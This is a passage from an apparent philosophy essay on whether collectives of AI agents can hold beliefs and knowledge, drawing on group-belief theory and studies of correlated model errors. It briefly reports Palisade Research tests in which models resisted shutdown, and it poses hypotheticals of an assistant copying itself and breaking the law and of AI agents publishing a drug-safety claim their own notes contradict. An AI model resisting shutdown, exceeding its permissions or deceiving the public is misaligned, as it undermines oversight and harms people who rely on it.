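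Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to something like the thread, a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think that a change of model breaks the thread into separate minds. They cite research in which Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line and guided the words leading up to it. If another model took over halfway through, it would receive the words so far but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead.

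They also take seriously the last view in the table, on which a single "helpful assistant" mind is present wherever the model runs in that persona. The main objection is that the runs share no memories. If one user convinces a run that an event happened and another convinces a second run that it didn't, the same mind believes both. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. But a person can drop the old belief because of new evidence, whereas neither run has access to what the other was told. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) makes the related point that being able to control a recurring disposition doesn't unify the computations into one persisting subject.

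Arbel and colleagues count agents by their goals. They imagine a home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection and ends up breaking the law. If the copies don't care what happens to one another, a penalty has to fall on the copy that did wrong, so the law should treat them as separate agents. If each copy is satisfied as long as any of them succeeds, the law should treat them as one.

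Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, as a sign that some models do care about their copies. Models that already resisted being shut down resisted more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. This is weak evidence, because the researchers also told the models that they would never run again, which alone could have had the same effect.

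For an epistemic agent, the most useful question is probably whether evidence that reaches one run can change what another concludes. In a thousand separate conversations it can't, so the runs are at most a thousand agents and don't form a collective. Runs that exchange messages do form a collective, but by Lewis-Martin's test they are one individual only if their activities also keep one another going. Even when runs count as separate agents, their conclusions aren't independent evidence, because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

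### Whether a group survives complete turnover

Organisms constantly replace the matter they are made of. The philosopher Hans Jonas called this "needful freedom", because an organism needs matter but doesn't depend on any particular piece of it. Lewis-Martin thinks the same is true of group agents. Suppose a collective of sixty AI agents replaces one member a day, and each newcomer reads the shared records and takes over an existing job. After two months none of the original members is left, but the work has never stopped, so the collective has survived.

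List and Pettit would track such a group by how its beliefs and desires evolve. Lewis-Martin objects that an observer first has to know which system those beliefs and desires belong to.

The case is harder if all sixty agents stop on Friday and sixty new ones start from the records on Monday. This breaks the loop, so a strict enactivist should probably conclude that one collective ended and a similar one began. But Beckmann and Butlin describe a comparable gap in a single model's operation. When a conversation moves to another server, the model usually reprocesses the transcript and rebuilds almost the same internal state. They think this could be either a new instance or the old one resuming after an interruption. A different model would build a different state from the same transcript, which they take as a strong sign that a new mind has replaced the old one.

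A collective whose new members run on a different model could likewise keep all its records but interpret them differently. If the old members recorded that a compound is toxic but left out the measurements, the new members won't know which results should overturn that judgement. The collective might then survive as an organisation but lose some of its ability to revise its judgements.

AI collectives can also be copied, which is rarely possible with a firm. If an engineer duplicated the whole collective, both versions could carry on its work, and each would have an equal claim to be the original. They would at least count as two individuals from then on under the enactive test, because each would continue if the other stopped.

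### Whether self-maintenance is only a feature of life

Until recently, every known agent was either alive or made up of living things, so self-maintenance and agency always occurred together. That doesn't show that agency requires self-maintenance. Lewis-Martin argues that the philosopher Carol Rovane makes a similar mistake when she defines agents by their commitment to being rational. Human agency is closely connected with thought, but thought may not be part of what agency is. Critics can make the same argument against the enactivists, who may have confused what keeps living agents going with what makes them agents. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves acknowledge that if having a mind consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world, it is hard to deny that systems like ChatGPT are agents.

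Enactivists can reply that they don't require an agent to be alive. Lewis-Martin's test doesn't depend on what a group is made of, and machines already do much of the work in some of the groups it covers. Barandiaran and Almendros also allow for self-maintenance above the level of metabolism. People sustain networks of habits, which give them goals beyond survival, such as writing a good philosophy paper. This reply answers the charge that the account is only about biology, but it doesn't show that an agent has to maintain itself.

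A better argument is that if a system doesn't maintain itself, somebody else has to decide where it ends and what counts as success for it. One observer could treat the citation agent as part of Anthropic's team and another could treat it as a separate service, and it is hard to say what would make either wrong. If a system maintains itself, where it ends and what counts as success for it don't depend on the observer.

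Suppose, however, that two collectives study drug safety with the same members, methods and records. One earns the money for its computing, while a charity has paid for the other's for fifty years. Both weigh the same evidence and correct the same mistakes, so it is hard to believe that only the first makes judgements. An enactivist could reply that the second collective still maintains itself if it repairs its records and replaces its members, just as a plant maintains itself on sunlight it doesn't produce. But if the charity's engineers took over those jobs, the collective could still weigh evidence as before, even though it no longer maintained itself.

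Enactivists may answer that nothing would then be at stake for the second collective, so the truth about the drug couldn't matter to it. Perhaps a group does need a stake in a question to care about the answer. But whether a drug is safe doesn't depend on what keeps the group in existence, and a false belief can help a group survive. If the second collective reliably changes its conclusions when the evidence changes, it already does what an epistemic agent has to do.

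Self-maintenance is more clearly connected to a collective's autonomy from its makers. If people supply the collective's computing and do all its repairs, they can end an inquiry by withdrawing their support. A collective that did both for itself could continue the inquiry after they lost interest.

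## The view that a knower must answer for its judgements

When somebody says that a drug is safe, other people may ask how they know. The speaker can then give evidence, or admit to having none and withdraw the claim. On the view that a knower must answer for its judgements, this exchange is part of what separates knowing something from merely containing information about it. An epistemic agent must be committed to its claims, which means defending them when challenged and withdrawing them if the defence fails. A collective of AI agents could be well organised, predictable and financially self-supporting, but on this view it would know nothing if nobody could hold it to its claims.

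### Believing something as a body

Margaret Gilbert developed an influential account of how a group commits itself to a judgement. In *Modelling collective belief*, Gilbert (1987) proposed that members have to accept a claim jointly for the group to believe it, and rejected the idea that a group believes whatever most of its members believe. Andersen (2017) sets out a later form of the account, in which a group believes a claim if its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. This commitment requires them to speak and act together as a single believer of the claim would.

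In *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, Schwengerer (2022) describes a board that has to fill a job. Some directors rank Maggie second and others rank her third, but she is the best compromise, so they jointly accept that she is the best candidate. The board now believes this, although no director does. If a director tells a journalist the next day that another candidate was better, she breaks a commitment to the other directors, and they may rebuke her. She can't end the commitment just by changing her mind, because all of them must agree to end it. By contrast, if most people in a park happen to think it will rain, any of them can change their mind without letting the others down.

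Joint commitment also requires more than an aggregation rule. The condition, as *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) states it, is common knowledge in the group that each member has openly expressed willingness to accept the claim together with the others. The three AI reviewers from the earlier example never express this willingness, so on Gilbert's account their panel believes nothing. An engineer could change this by showing them the verdict and asking each to accept it openly. Whether the agents on the July message board made a joint commitment depends on what they wrote there and whether they held one another to it.

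Joint commitments are hard to undo, which is a problem for an epistemic agent. If one director learns that Maggie invented her degree, the board should drop its judgement at once, but one stubborn colleague can keep the commitment in force. A member who owes it to the others not to contradict the group may also keep quiet about evidence that the group is wrong. A collective could reduce both problems by committing to a way of reopening questions as well as to its answers.

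Another worry is that committing to act like a believer sounds like committing to put on a performance. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* responds with a revised account, on which people collectively believe a claim if they are jointly committed to it as true. This is closer to what we mean by belief, but it isn't obvious that it prevents people from committing to a claim they know is false.

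### When a company's position contradicts what its scientists know

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that joint acceptance makes it too easy for a group to avoid lying. Suppose a company's scientists discover that the painkiller it sells damages the liver. All five directors read the findings and believe them. Because the truth would ruin sales, they agree that the company's official position is that the drug is safe, and they advertise it as safe.

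On Lackey's definition, to lie is to state something that you believe is false, with the intention to deceive. But if joint acceptance determines what a group believes, this company believes that its drug is safe, so its advertisements are sincere. Lackey concludes that joint acceptance can't be what group belief is. Her own account, which Nagel (2023), in *New Frontiers in Epistemic Evaluation*, quotes in full, refers to a group's operative members, who are the people with a say in its decisions. A group believes a claim if and only if:

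- a significant percentage of its operative members believe it;
- their grounds for believing it, added together, are not substantively incoherent.

The directors all believe, on the same grounds, that the drug is harmful, so the company believes this too and its advertisements are lies.

Lackey separately sets two conditions for a group's belief to be justified. First, a significant percentage of the operative members must justifiably hold the belief, and their combined grounds must be coherent. Second, if the members disclosed all the relevant evidence and discussed it rationally, the claim would still have to be sufficiently probable.

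The next table applies these accounts to three versions of the story. In each version the directors jointly accept that the drug is safe.

| | Joint acceptance: the company believes the drug is | Lackey: the company believes the drug is | Is the belief that Lackey ascribes justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The directors have read the findings and believe them | safe | harmful | yes |
| The directors never open the scientists' report and sincerely think the drug is safe | safe | safe | no |
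| The directors who know the truth give their seats to newcomers who distrust the scientists | safe | safe | unclear |

The belief in the second row is unjustified because the scientists belong to the company, and full disclosure would reveal what they know. The third row is Nagel's objection about a tobacco company. By packing its board with sincere believers, a company can stop lying without becoming any less responsible for the harm it does. Nagel suggests that if its responsibility stays the same while its belief changes completely, our sense of who is responsible may be a poor guide to what groups believe. The company's new belief might even count as justified, since the new board members could discuss the evidence at length and remain unconvinced.

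Schwengerer defends joint acceptance by arguing that a company like the one in the first row is making an epistemic mistake, not lying. Either it has the scientists' evidence and fails to adjust its belief, or it has refused to accept the evidence and so lacks evidence it ought to have. He compares the second fault to that of a physicist who skips every talk that might refute his favourite theory. His account explains why we would blame the company, but it seems to misdescribe what the directors did. Unlike the physicist, who avoids evidence, the directors have read it, believe it and are telling customers the opposite.

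Pettit's premise-based rule faces the same charge. Suppose one director of a company thinks smoking causes only lung cancer, another only emphysema, and a third only heart disease. All three think smoking is harmful, but two of the three reject each disease as an effect, so on this rule the company believes that smoking is safe. Lackey thinks the company would be lying if it said so.

*Believing is said of groups in many ways* replies with the example of a public health committee that has honest intentions and misleading evidence. Each of its three members is 99 per cent sure that smoking doesn't cause two of three diseases and 93 per cent sure that it doesn't cause the other, and each is less sure about a different disease. Members accept only claims they are at least 95 per cent sure of, so none accepts that smoking is safe. But the committee's average confidence for each disease is 97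 per cent. If the three risks tend to occur together, the committee could be more than 95 per cent sure that smoking causes none of the diseases, and could honestly say so. If the risks are independent, its confidence is 0.97³, or about 91 per cent, which is too low. The premise-based rule gives the same result in both cases because it counts only yes and no votes. Lackey is therefore right that the rule can ascribe the wrong belief to a group, but a group isn't always lying when its statement contradicts what every member thinks.

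### Grounds that conflict and evidence that groups ignore

Lackey requires coherent grounds because of cases like one in *When do groups know*, from The Philosophers' Magazine. Ninety-nine prison guards believe, with good reason, that exactly one prisoner is planning an escape. A third suspect Alan, a third Bart and a third Chris, and they all know that nobody else could be involved. So 66 guards think it isn't Alan, 66 think it isn't Bart and 66 think it isn't Chris. A group that went by majorities would believe both that somebody is planning an escape and that nobody is.

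Lackey avoids the contradiction by denying that the guards as a group are justified in believing that anyone is planning to escape. But a governor who heard the same warning from 99 guards would be foolish to ignore it. AI agents could easily end up in the same position as the guards, for example if sixty of them agree that a proof contains an error but disagree about which line it is in.

Nagel also doubts that conflicting grounds prevent a group from having a belief. She imagines a group whose members oppose a vaccine and agree that it doesn't prevent serious illness. Half of them think the manufacturer faked its data, while the other half think the disease isn't serious. Their shared claim still explains what the group does, including whom it expels. Nagel suggests that we could call the group's belief irrational rather than deny that it has one, as we do with a person whose reasons conflict.

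Lackey's other main worry is that groups can choose their evidence. If the directors could remove the liver findings from the company's evidence by refusing to accept them, they could justify almost anything. But groups sometimes have a good reason to ignore evidence. In one case in *When do groups know*, every juror has heard reliable hearsay that the defendant fled the scene with blood on his clothes, but the judge has excluded it. Defenders of joint acceptance conclude that the jury justifiably believes that the defendant is innocent, although no juror does. The jury seems to differ from the directors because it follows a rule that somebody else applies to every defendant, while the directors exclude evidence because of what it shows. A collective of AI agents that kept unreviewed papers out of its shared records would be more like the jury, as long as it excluded welcome and unwelcome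 papers alike.

### The same story with AI agents

Suppose the painkiller company hands its safety work to five AI agents. They share a store of findings and publish statements under one name, and each agent's notes record that the drug damages the liver. The company instructs the agents to adopt the position that there are no known safety problems. Each agent sends the others a message accepting this position, and they publish it.

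On the joint acceptance account, the collective believes the drug is safe. On Lackey's account, what the collective believes depends on whether the agents believe what is in their notes. If they do, the collective believes the drug is harmful, and its statement is a lie as long as it intends to deceive. If the agents have only as-if beliefs, the collective has no belief about the drug, and only the people who wrote the instruction are lying.

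An investigator could look for evidence of what the agents believe by giving them a task that depends on the answer, such as choosing a painkiller for a patient with a weak liver. If they avoid the drug, they are relying on their notes rather than the published statement. This result wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks belief requires consciousness, but it would show that the collective's official position doesn't guide its members.

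Nagel's objection is more serious for AI agents than for directors. A company has to find sincere directors, but it can create sincere agents by deleting the liver data from the shared store and starting five new ones. The new agents would have no record of any damage and could honestly report that they knew of none. If justification depends on what the current members could tell one another, even full disclosure would not help, because none of them has the data. In Brown's *Lackey on group justified belief and evidence*, the condition also covers evidence that members should have had. On that version, the belief is unjustified if the new agents should have had the deleted data.

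### Dealing with a group as a way of finding out

Gilbert and Lackey look for group belief in what happens among the members, while Pettit considers how outsiders can tell that a group is an agent. In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, he distinguishes evidence of how something interacts with its impersonal surroundings from evidence of how it interacts with other agents. A fox finding its way round a fence is evidence of the first kind. Pettit thinks that, in practice, only the second kind can establish that a group is an agent.

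A delivery company illustrates why. If its drivers find a way round a flooded road, their skill is enough to explain it. But suppose the company promises a customer a table by May, answers her complaint in June and refunds her in July, each time through a different employee. She has dealt with something that kept track of what it owed her, even if none of the three employees knew about all three exchanges.

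Pettit thinks that every group we recognise as an agent can make contracts and commitments. Pettit (2023) divides group agency into five elements: flexibility in pursuing purposes, the acquiescence of individuals, authorising a voice, constructing a voice, and a capacity for commitment. The delivery company would fail its customer if it had no voice that its employees went along with, or if one employee's answer contradicted another's.

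This test requires more than the intentional stance does. An observer can predict that a company will deliver late because it always does, and a late delivery confirms the prediction. A customer who was promised delivery in May can complain that the company broke its word. Only something that can commit itself can break its word, so the customer treats the company as answerable for what it said, which the observer doesn't have to do.

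The test may be less reliable for AI collectives. A thousand employees would struggle to give one customer a consistent story, so if they do, something is presumably coordinating their work. But a language model can hold a fluent conversation with no group behind it. In a team like Anthropic's, the lead agent could answer every question about the report in the team's name without consulting any subagent, and the person asking might not notice.

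Zhao, Li and Zhang (2026), in *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use*, deny that AI is a real collective subject. They point out that it can support one claim in one answer and a different claim in the next, and they see no structure in it for continuously defending either. This fairly describes a model that answers separate users with no shared memory. A collective with common records and lasting roles might still be able to defend a position, but someone would have to test whether it does.

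### Signs that a collective stands by a claim

Suppose a collective of sixty AI agents announces that a compound is safe. One sign that it stands by this claim would be that different members give the same answer however the question is worded, and don't give in when a questioner presses them without new evidence. Agents that run on the same model may agree without any contact, so the questioner should also ask a copy of the model that has never seen the collective's records. If that copy says it doesn't know and the members all say the compound is safe, the position probably belongs to the collective and not just to the model.

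The members should also be able to give the reasons that actually led to the conclusion. Language models can write a plausible justification for an answer they reached in some other way. A researcher could check for this by copying the whole collective and removing the trial its members cite. If the copy reaches the same conclusion with the same confidence but cites something else, the trial was probably not the real reason.

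The hardest requirement is that a correction should reach every member. If the trial turns out to be fraudulent and one agent admits this to the person who pointed it out, the other 59 also have to stop relying on the trial and revise any conclusions they drew from it. A researcher could measure how many members still use the claim an hour later, and whether those who received the original announcement get a retraction. If one member apologised while the rest carried on as before, the collective would not have been committed to the claim.

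Anthropic's team of research agents lasts for only one run, so it can't pass this last test by itself. But a scientific journal can retract a forty-year-old paper after the editors who accepted it have died, because their successors have the records and the authority. A new team of agents could likewise answer for an old report if it inherited the evidence and somebody had given it the job.

Marchal and colleagues set out requirements that cover much of the same ground. They think that an AI system has to meet three conditions before people can trust it as a source of knowledge:

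- *Demonstrable competence*: the system can tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and it keeps its knowledge up to date. If it learns that there is a new pope, for example, it should also reconsider what it says about the Catholic Church's views.
- *Falsifiability*: it can provide an audit trail that shows how it reached a conclusion, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and under what conditions the conclusion would no longer hold.
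- *Epistemically virtuous behaviour*: it is truthful, admits the limits of what it knows and is disposed to revise its beliefs.

They would also like agents to log their exchanges in a standard form, in logs that nobody can alter. When two trustworthy agents disagree, a third could then examine both logs and settle the dispute. Public records would list retracted false outputs.

These are conditions for trusting a system, and Marchal and colleagues leave open whether the system has justified beliefs. Most of the conditions concern single agents. Sixty agents could each keep a perfect log while none could explain why the collective reached its conclusion. Even a complete audit trail isn't quite the same as answering for a claim. An accountant can discover fraud in a company's books without the company admitting to it. To be answerable, a collective would have to use such records itself when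 somebody challenged it.

### Whether the knower has to include a person

Some philosophers think that no AI system could meet these demands by itself, because it wouldn't understand its own answers. *Experts or Authorities* (2024) argues that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities, which AI systems lack however accurate they are. The paper is responding to scholars who hold that people ought to defer to very accurate AI systems as experts. But if a person successfully makes the system part of their own thinking, the paper argues, the two together form a hybrid agent that can be an expert. On this view, someone who asks whether to trust an AI diagnosis should be asking about the doctor and the system as a pair.

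Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, gives a related reason for doubt by distinguishing reliable information from reflective knowledge, which requires understanding the basis for a claim or at least having assessed the reliability of its source. On this account, language models reliably pass on information whose basis other people have established, but they lack reflective knowledge themselves.

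One reply is that understanding may not be necessary. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, and Marchal and colleagues adopt a similar view of AI outputs. But this reply gives up the idea that a knower must answer for its judgements, since a thermometer can be reliable without being able to defend its readings.

A better reply is that the human partner doesn't always contribute understanding. The hybrid view suits a doctor who understands the patient's illness and uses a system to check a scan. It is less convincing for Gusev and Bernal Neira's swarms, which produced more draft papers and proofs than the researchers could check. If no person has read a proof, including a person in the system adds no understanding of it. Hila's account of transmission doesn't fit the swarms well either, because nobody had established the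 new result on the Riemann hypothesis in advance, even if the agents relied on methods that people had developed.

Nagel gives an everyday example of apparent knowledge with no human knower. She thinks Google knows where she had dinner at a conference, because she searched for the restaurant, followed Google's map there and stayed for about ninety minutes. Presumably no Google employee has any belief about where she ate. She considers counting algorithms as operative members of the company, but wonders whether people have created a new kind of agent that doesn't fit our usual ways of judging minds. Someone who ties knowledge to answerability could say that Google has only a record of her dinner until it can explain and correct what it has inferred.

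If an AI collective could explain a proof, deal with new objections and withdraw a step that turned out to be wrong, it is hard to say what understanding it would still lack. A critic might reply that it had nothing to lose by being wrong, and Zhao and colleagues stress that AI faces no real consequences when its judgements fail. But suppose a mathematician publishes a theorem under a false name and answers every objection by anonymous letter. Nobody can punish or embarrass her, yet she still knows that the theorem is true. The threat of a penalty matters more to her readers, because it would give them more reason to rely on her before they had checked the proof.

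## How well groups of AI systems pool evidence and correct errors

People who can't check an answer tend to trust it more when several sources agree. Whether they should depends on how the sources came to agree. The same question arises in an AI collective that relies on its members to corroborate each other, as *AI-Supervisor* does.

### What the jury theorem promises

The classic mathematical reason to trust a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them right. Suppose that an odd number of members, *n*, vote on such a question, that each is right with probability *p*, and that their mistakes are independent, so that learning that one member is wrong tells you nothing about the others. The probability that the majority is right is

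Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*. Here *k* is how many members are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which ones they are. With three members who are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. With 101 members, it is right about 98 per cent of the time. The theorem says that if *p* is above one-half, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. The same arithmetic works against members who are right less than half the time. If each of the 101 were right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 2 per cent of the time.

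Independence matters just as much as competence. Suppose that on half of all questions the members share a line of thought and all give the same answer, which is itself right 60 per cent of the time. On the other half they answer independently. Each member is still right 60 per cent of the time, but the accuracy of a majority of 101 is now

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.79.

Adding more copies to the group can raise the 0.98 to 1, but it does not improve the shared answers, so the group cannot exceed 80 per cent.

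| Members | Majority right if always independent | Majority right if they share one answer half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% |
| Without limit | approaches 100% | approaches 80% |

Correlated errors can even make a majority worse than a single voter, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes.

Independent members should disagree quite often. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time, yet at least two advisers end up on each side in about 61 per cent of votes. Such a split may alarm a user, but it is normal. A panel of imperfect advisers that hardly ever splits is more worrying. The questions may be easy, but the advisers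 may also be making the same mistakes, and a user can't tell from the votes alone whether a unanimous panel is right.

Even when the theorem's conditions hold, a group can be accurate without being an agent. Suppose 101 strangers post their answers to a clerk, who counts them. The majority answer is right 98 per cent of the time because the strangers' mistakes tend to cancel out. But the strangers have no common aim, and voting separately on each question gives the group no autonomy from its members. On List's account, a company that badly misreads its market can still be an agent, because agents can be wrong. We can therefore use a group's accuracy to judge how far to rely on its answers, but not to judge whether the group is an agent.

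### How often different models make the same mistake

The theorem would favour AI collectives if language models from different companies made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both answered wrongly. In one set of results, from 71 models on 14,042 questions, they did so about 60 per cent of the time. Models that picked at random among the three wrong options would have agreed 33 per cent of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random picks.

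Some wrong options are more tempting than others to anybody, so models could share mistakes more often than chance would predict without having anything special in common. But the reason for the shared mistakes doesn't affect whether a vote will help. It is more troubling that models with higher accuracy shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

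Unlike Kim and colleagues, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, though still not independent ones, when they wrote programs. Its score is zero if two models' programs fail on the same inputs only as often as independence predicts. The most correlated pair of weak models scored 2.40, while the least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.80. The findings may differ because Kim and colleagues measured whether two models that both failed gave the same wrong answer, while the study of code measured whether they failed on the same inputs.

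Shared mistakes can make a panel worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, and the paper suggests that the collective in a sense "knows" the answer, although combining the votes alone can't recover it. This overstates what the collective knows, because a group doesn't know an answer that one of its members gave unless it can tell which member is right. If each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would produce at least one right answer about 98.7 per cent of the time.

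Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on how much independence a panel has. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, then *k* models carry as much information as

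*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. An endless panel with the same correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 per cent of the time. Kohli estimated that nine independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. When all nine members agreed, they were still wrong on about one question in eleven. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a user would need to know in advance which member was best.

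Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. People often disagree about questions like these, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings that most people don't share. This objection has less force against *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026), which used tasks such as checking a solution to a mathematical problem or a short program. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models.

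In Li and Hai's model, each agent's judgement has a part that all agents share and a part of its own. A vote can cancel out only the second. If each agent is right with probability *p* and the correlation due to the shared part is ρ, the majority's error can never fall below

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Openly available models from different families had a correlation of about 0.6. For agents that are right 80 per cent of the time, the formula then gives an error of about 14 per cent, so a panel of unlimited size would remove less than a third of a single agent's mistakes. Repeated runs of one model were far worse, with a median correlation of 1.00. They were practically the same voter.

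Counting companies or model families can therefore overstate how diverse a group is, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns. Differences in the members' input may matter more. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that ran on the same model but used different kinds of input to identify who was speaking in recordings of city council meetings. Between 24 and 30 per cent of each classifier's errors were made by neither of the others. A majority vote among the three was right 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than any of them alone. Voting is still a form of averaging, but it helped here because the different inputs led to partly different errors.

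### Facts that only one member holds

A vote combines opinions, but a group may also need to combine facts. Social psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts every member knows favour a wrong answer, while the facts known to just one member each favour the right answer when pooled. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) assembled 65 such tasks for language models.

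In one task, four agents choose between three places of refuge. Their shared information is that West City has hotels with supplies, East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one fact that the others lack: the river is just below the bridge to West City, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, or a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel and leave North Hill, which has a driveway as well as trails. Nobody tells the agents that they have different information.

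Across 15 models, single agents that received all the facts chose correctly 80.7 per cent of the time, while groups that had to pool the facts through discussion did so 30.1 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67.1 per cent, 31 points below its score with all the facts. Human groups have the same weakness. On three of the tasks, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent, but people who had all the facts from the start scored 60.4 per cent. Discussion raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent when they had all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites an analysis of many earlier human studies, which found that groups spent much more time discussing information everybody knew than information only one member knew.

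To find which step fails, Li and colleagues then made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round. On 18 of the tasks, scores rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 groups and from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash groups. The agents could evidently reason from the facts once they had them. Without this requirement, they failed to mention what they knew and to ask what others knew, and often settled on the option that the shared facts favoured.

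More discussion didn't reliably improve accuracy. GPT-4.1 groups did best with 15 rounds of discussion and worse with 20. Instructing the agents to share everything raised their accuracy to only 46.7 per cent on three tasks. Discussion improved accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one in groups of seven, though the larger groups did different tasks, and only five of them. Telling one member to be adversarial raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent but cut that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent.

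Groups did better with a simple procedure. In each of two rounds, every agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summed up the evidence and voted. Groups running on three different models scored between 73 and 80 per cent with this procedure, compared with between 4 and 17 per cent without it on the same 18 tasks. The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored 55 per cent across the whole set of tasks without the procedure. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at asking each other questions.

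Success on these tasks is closer to collective judgement than a majority vote is, because the group reaches a conclusion that no member initially had the evidence for. But once the agents have shared everything they know, each can work out the answer alone. The group has then gathered the evidence together, though each member may still be judging it separately. Failures are more revealing, because they show that a group can miss evidence it already has when its members never ask what the others know.

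### Whether debate improves on a vote

In a debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own before the group decides. Early studies found that debating groups did better than single agents, but the gain could come from the discussion, from having several answers to choose from, or both. To separate these effects, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared three forms of debate with a simple vote on the agents' first answers. Five agents answered questions from seven sets, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense.

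| Average accuracy over the seven sets | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting did better than debate on average with both models. The difference was largest in arithmetic, where Qwen agents were right 99 per cent of the time when they voted and 67 per cent of the time after three rounds of open debate. Debate did slightly better on some question sets, such as the medical questions for Qwen. Choi and colleagues also tested a larger Qwen model and again found that voting accounted for most of the gain.

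The five agents in the arithmetic experiment all ran on one model, yet their vote corrected most mistakes. This seems to conflict with Li and Hai's finding that repeated runs of one model are practically the same voter. The type of question probably explains the difference. A model can make many different errors in a long sum, so its wrong answers rarely match, but it may approve a false claim because of something it has learned, in which case it will make the same mistake on every run.

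Choi and colleagues explain the weakness of debate with a mathematical model in which an agent counts its peers' answers as evidence. Suppose an agent starts with a tally of three for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. It then hears from five agents like itself. On average, three give the right answer and two the wrong one, so the tally becomes six to four, which is still 60 per cent. In a particular debate, the agent may hear five right answers and move to 80 per cent, or five wrong ones and move to 30 per cent. Averaged over many such debates, however, its belief in the right answer stays at 60 per cent. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. If the same five agents vote before they talk, and their answers are independent, the majority is right about 68 per cent of the time. Debating first can undo this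 gain, because agents that have influenced one another are more likely to be wrong together.

The argument assumes that agents count each other's answers and ignore the reasons for them, which is why debate doesn't help in the model. But an agent that finds a gap in another's proof has learned something it couldn't learn by counting answers, and its belief may then move towards the truth. Choi and colleagues got better results from debates they had redesigned to give right answers more influence than wrong ones.

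Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a way to tell real collaboration from the benefit of more computing. They divide the group's performance by the best that a single agent could achieve with the same resources and no collaboration, so a ratio above 1 means that collaboration helped. Choi and colleagues didn't calculate this ratio, but their averages allow a rough version. The baseline can be a vote among five separate runs, which involves no collaboration. The best form of debate then scores about 0.96 with either model, although the resources weren't equal because the debaters produced more text. Most of the gain over a single agent in these experiments therefore came from averaging. Even a ratio above 1 would show only that the members help each other, as two people might by checking each other's sums, and not that the group is itself an agent.

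### Standing up to a wrong majority

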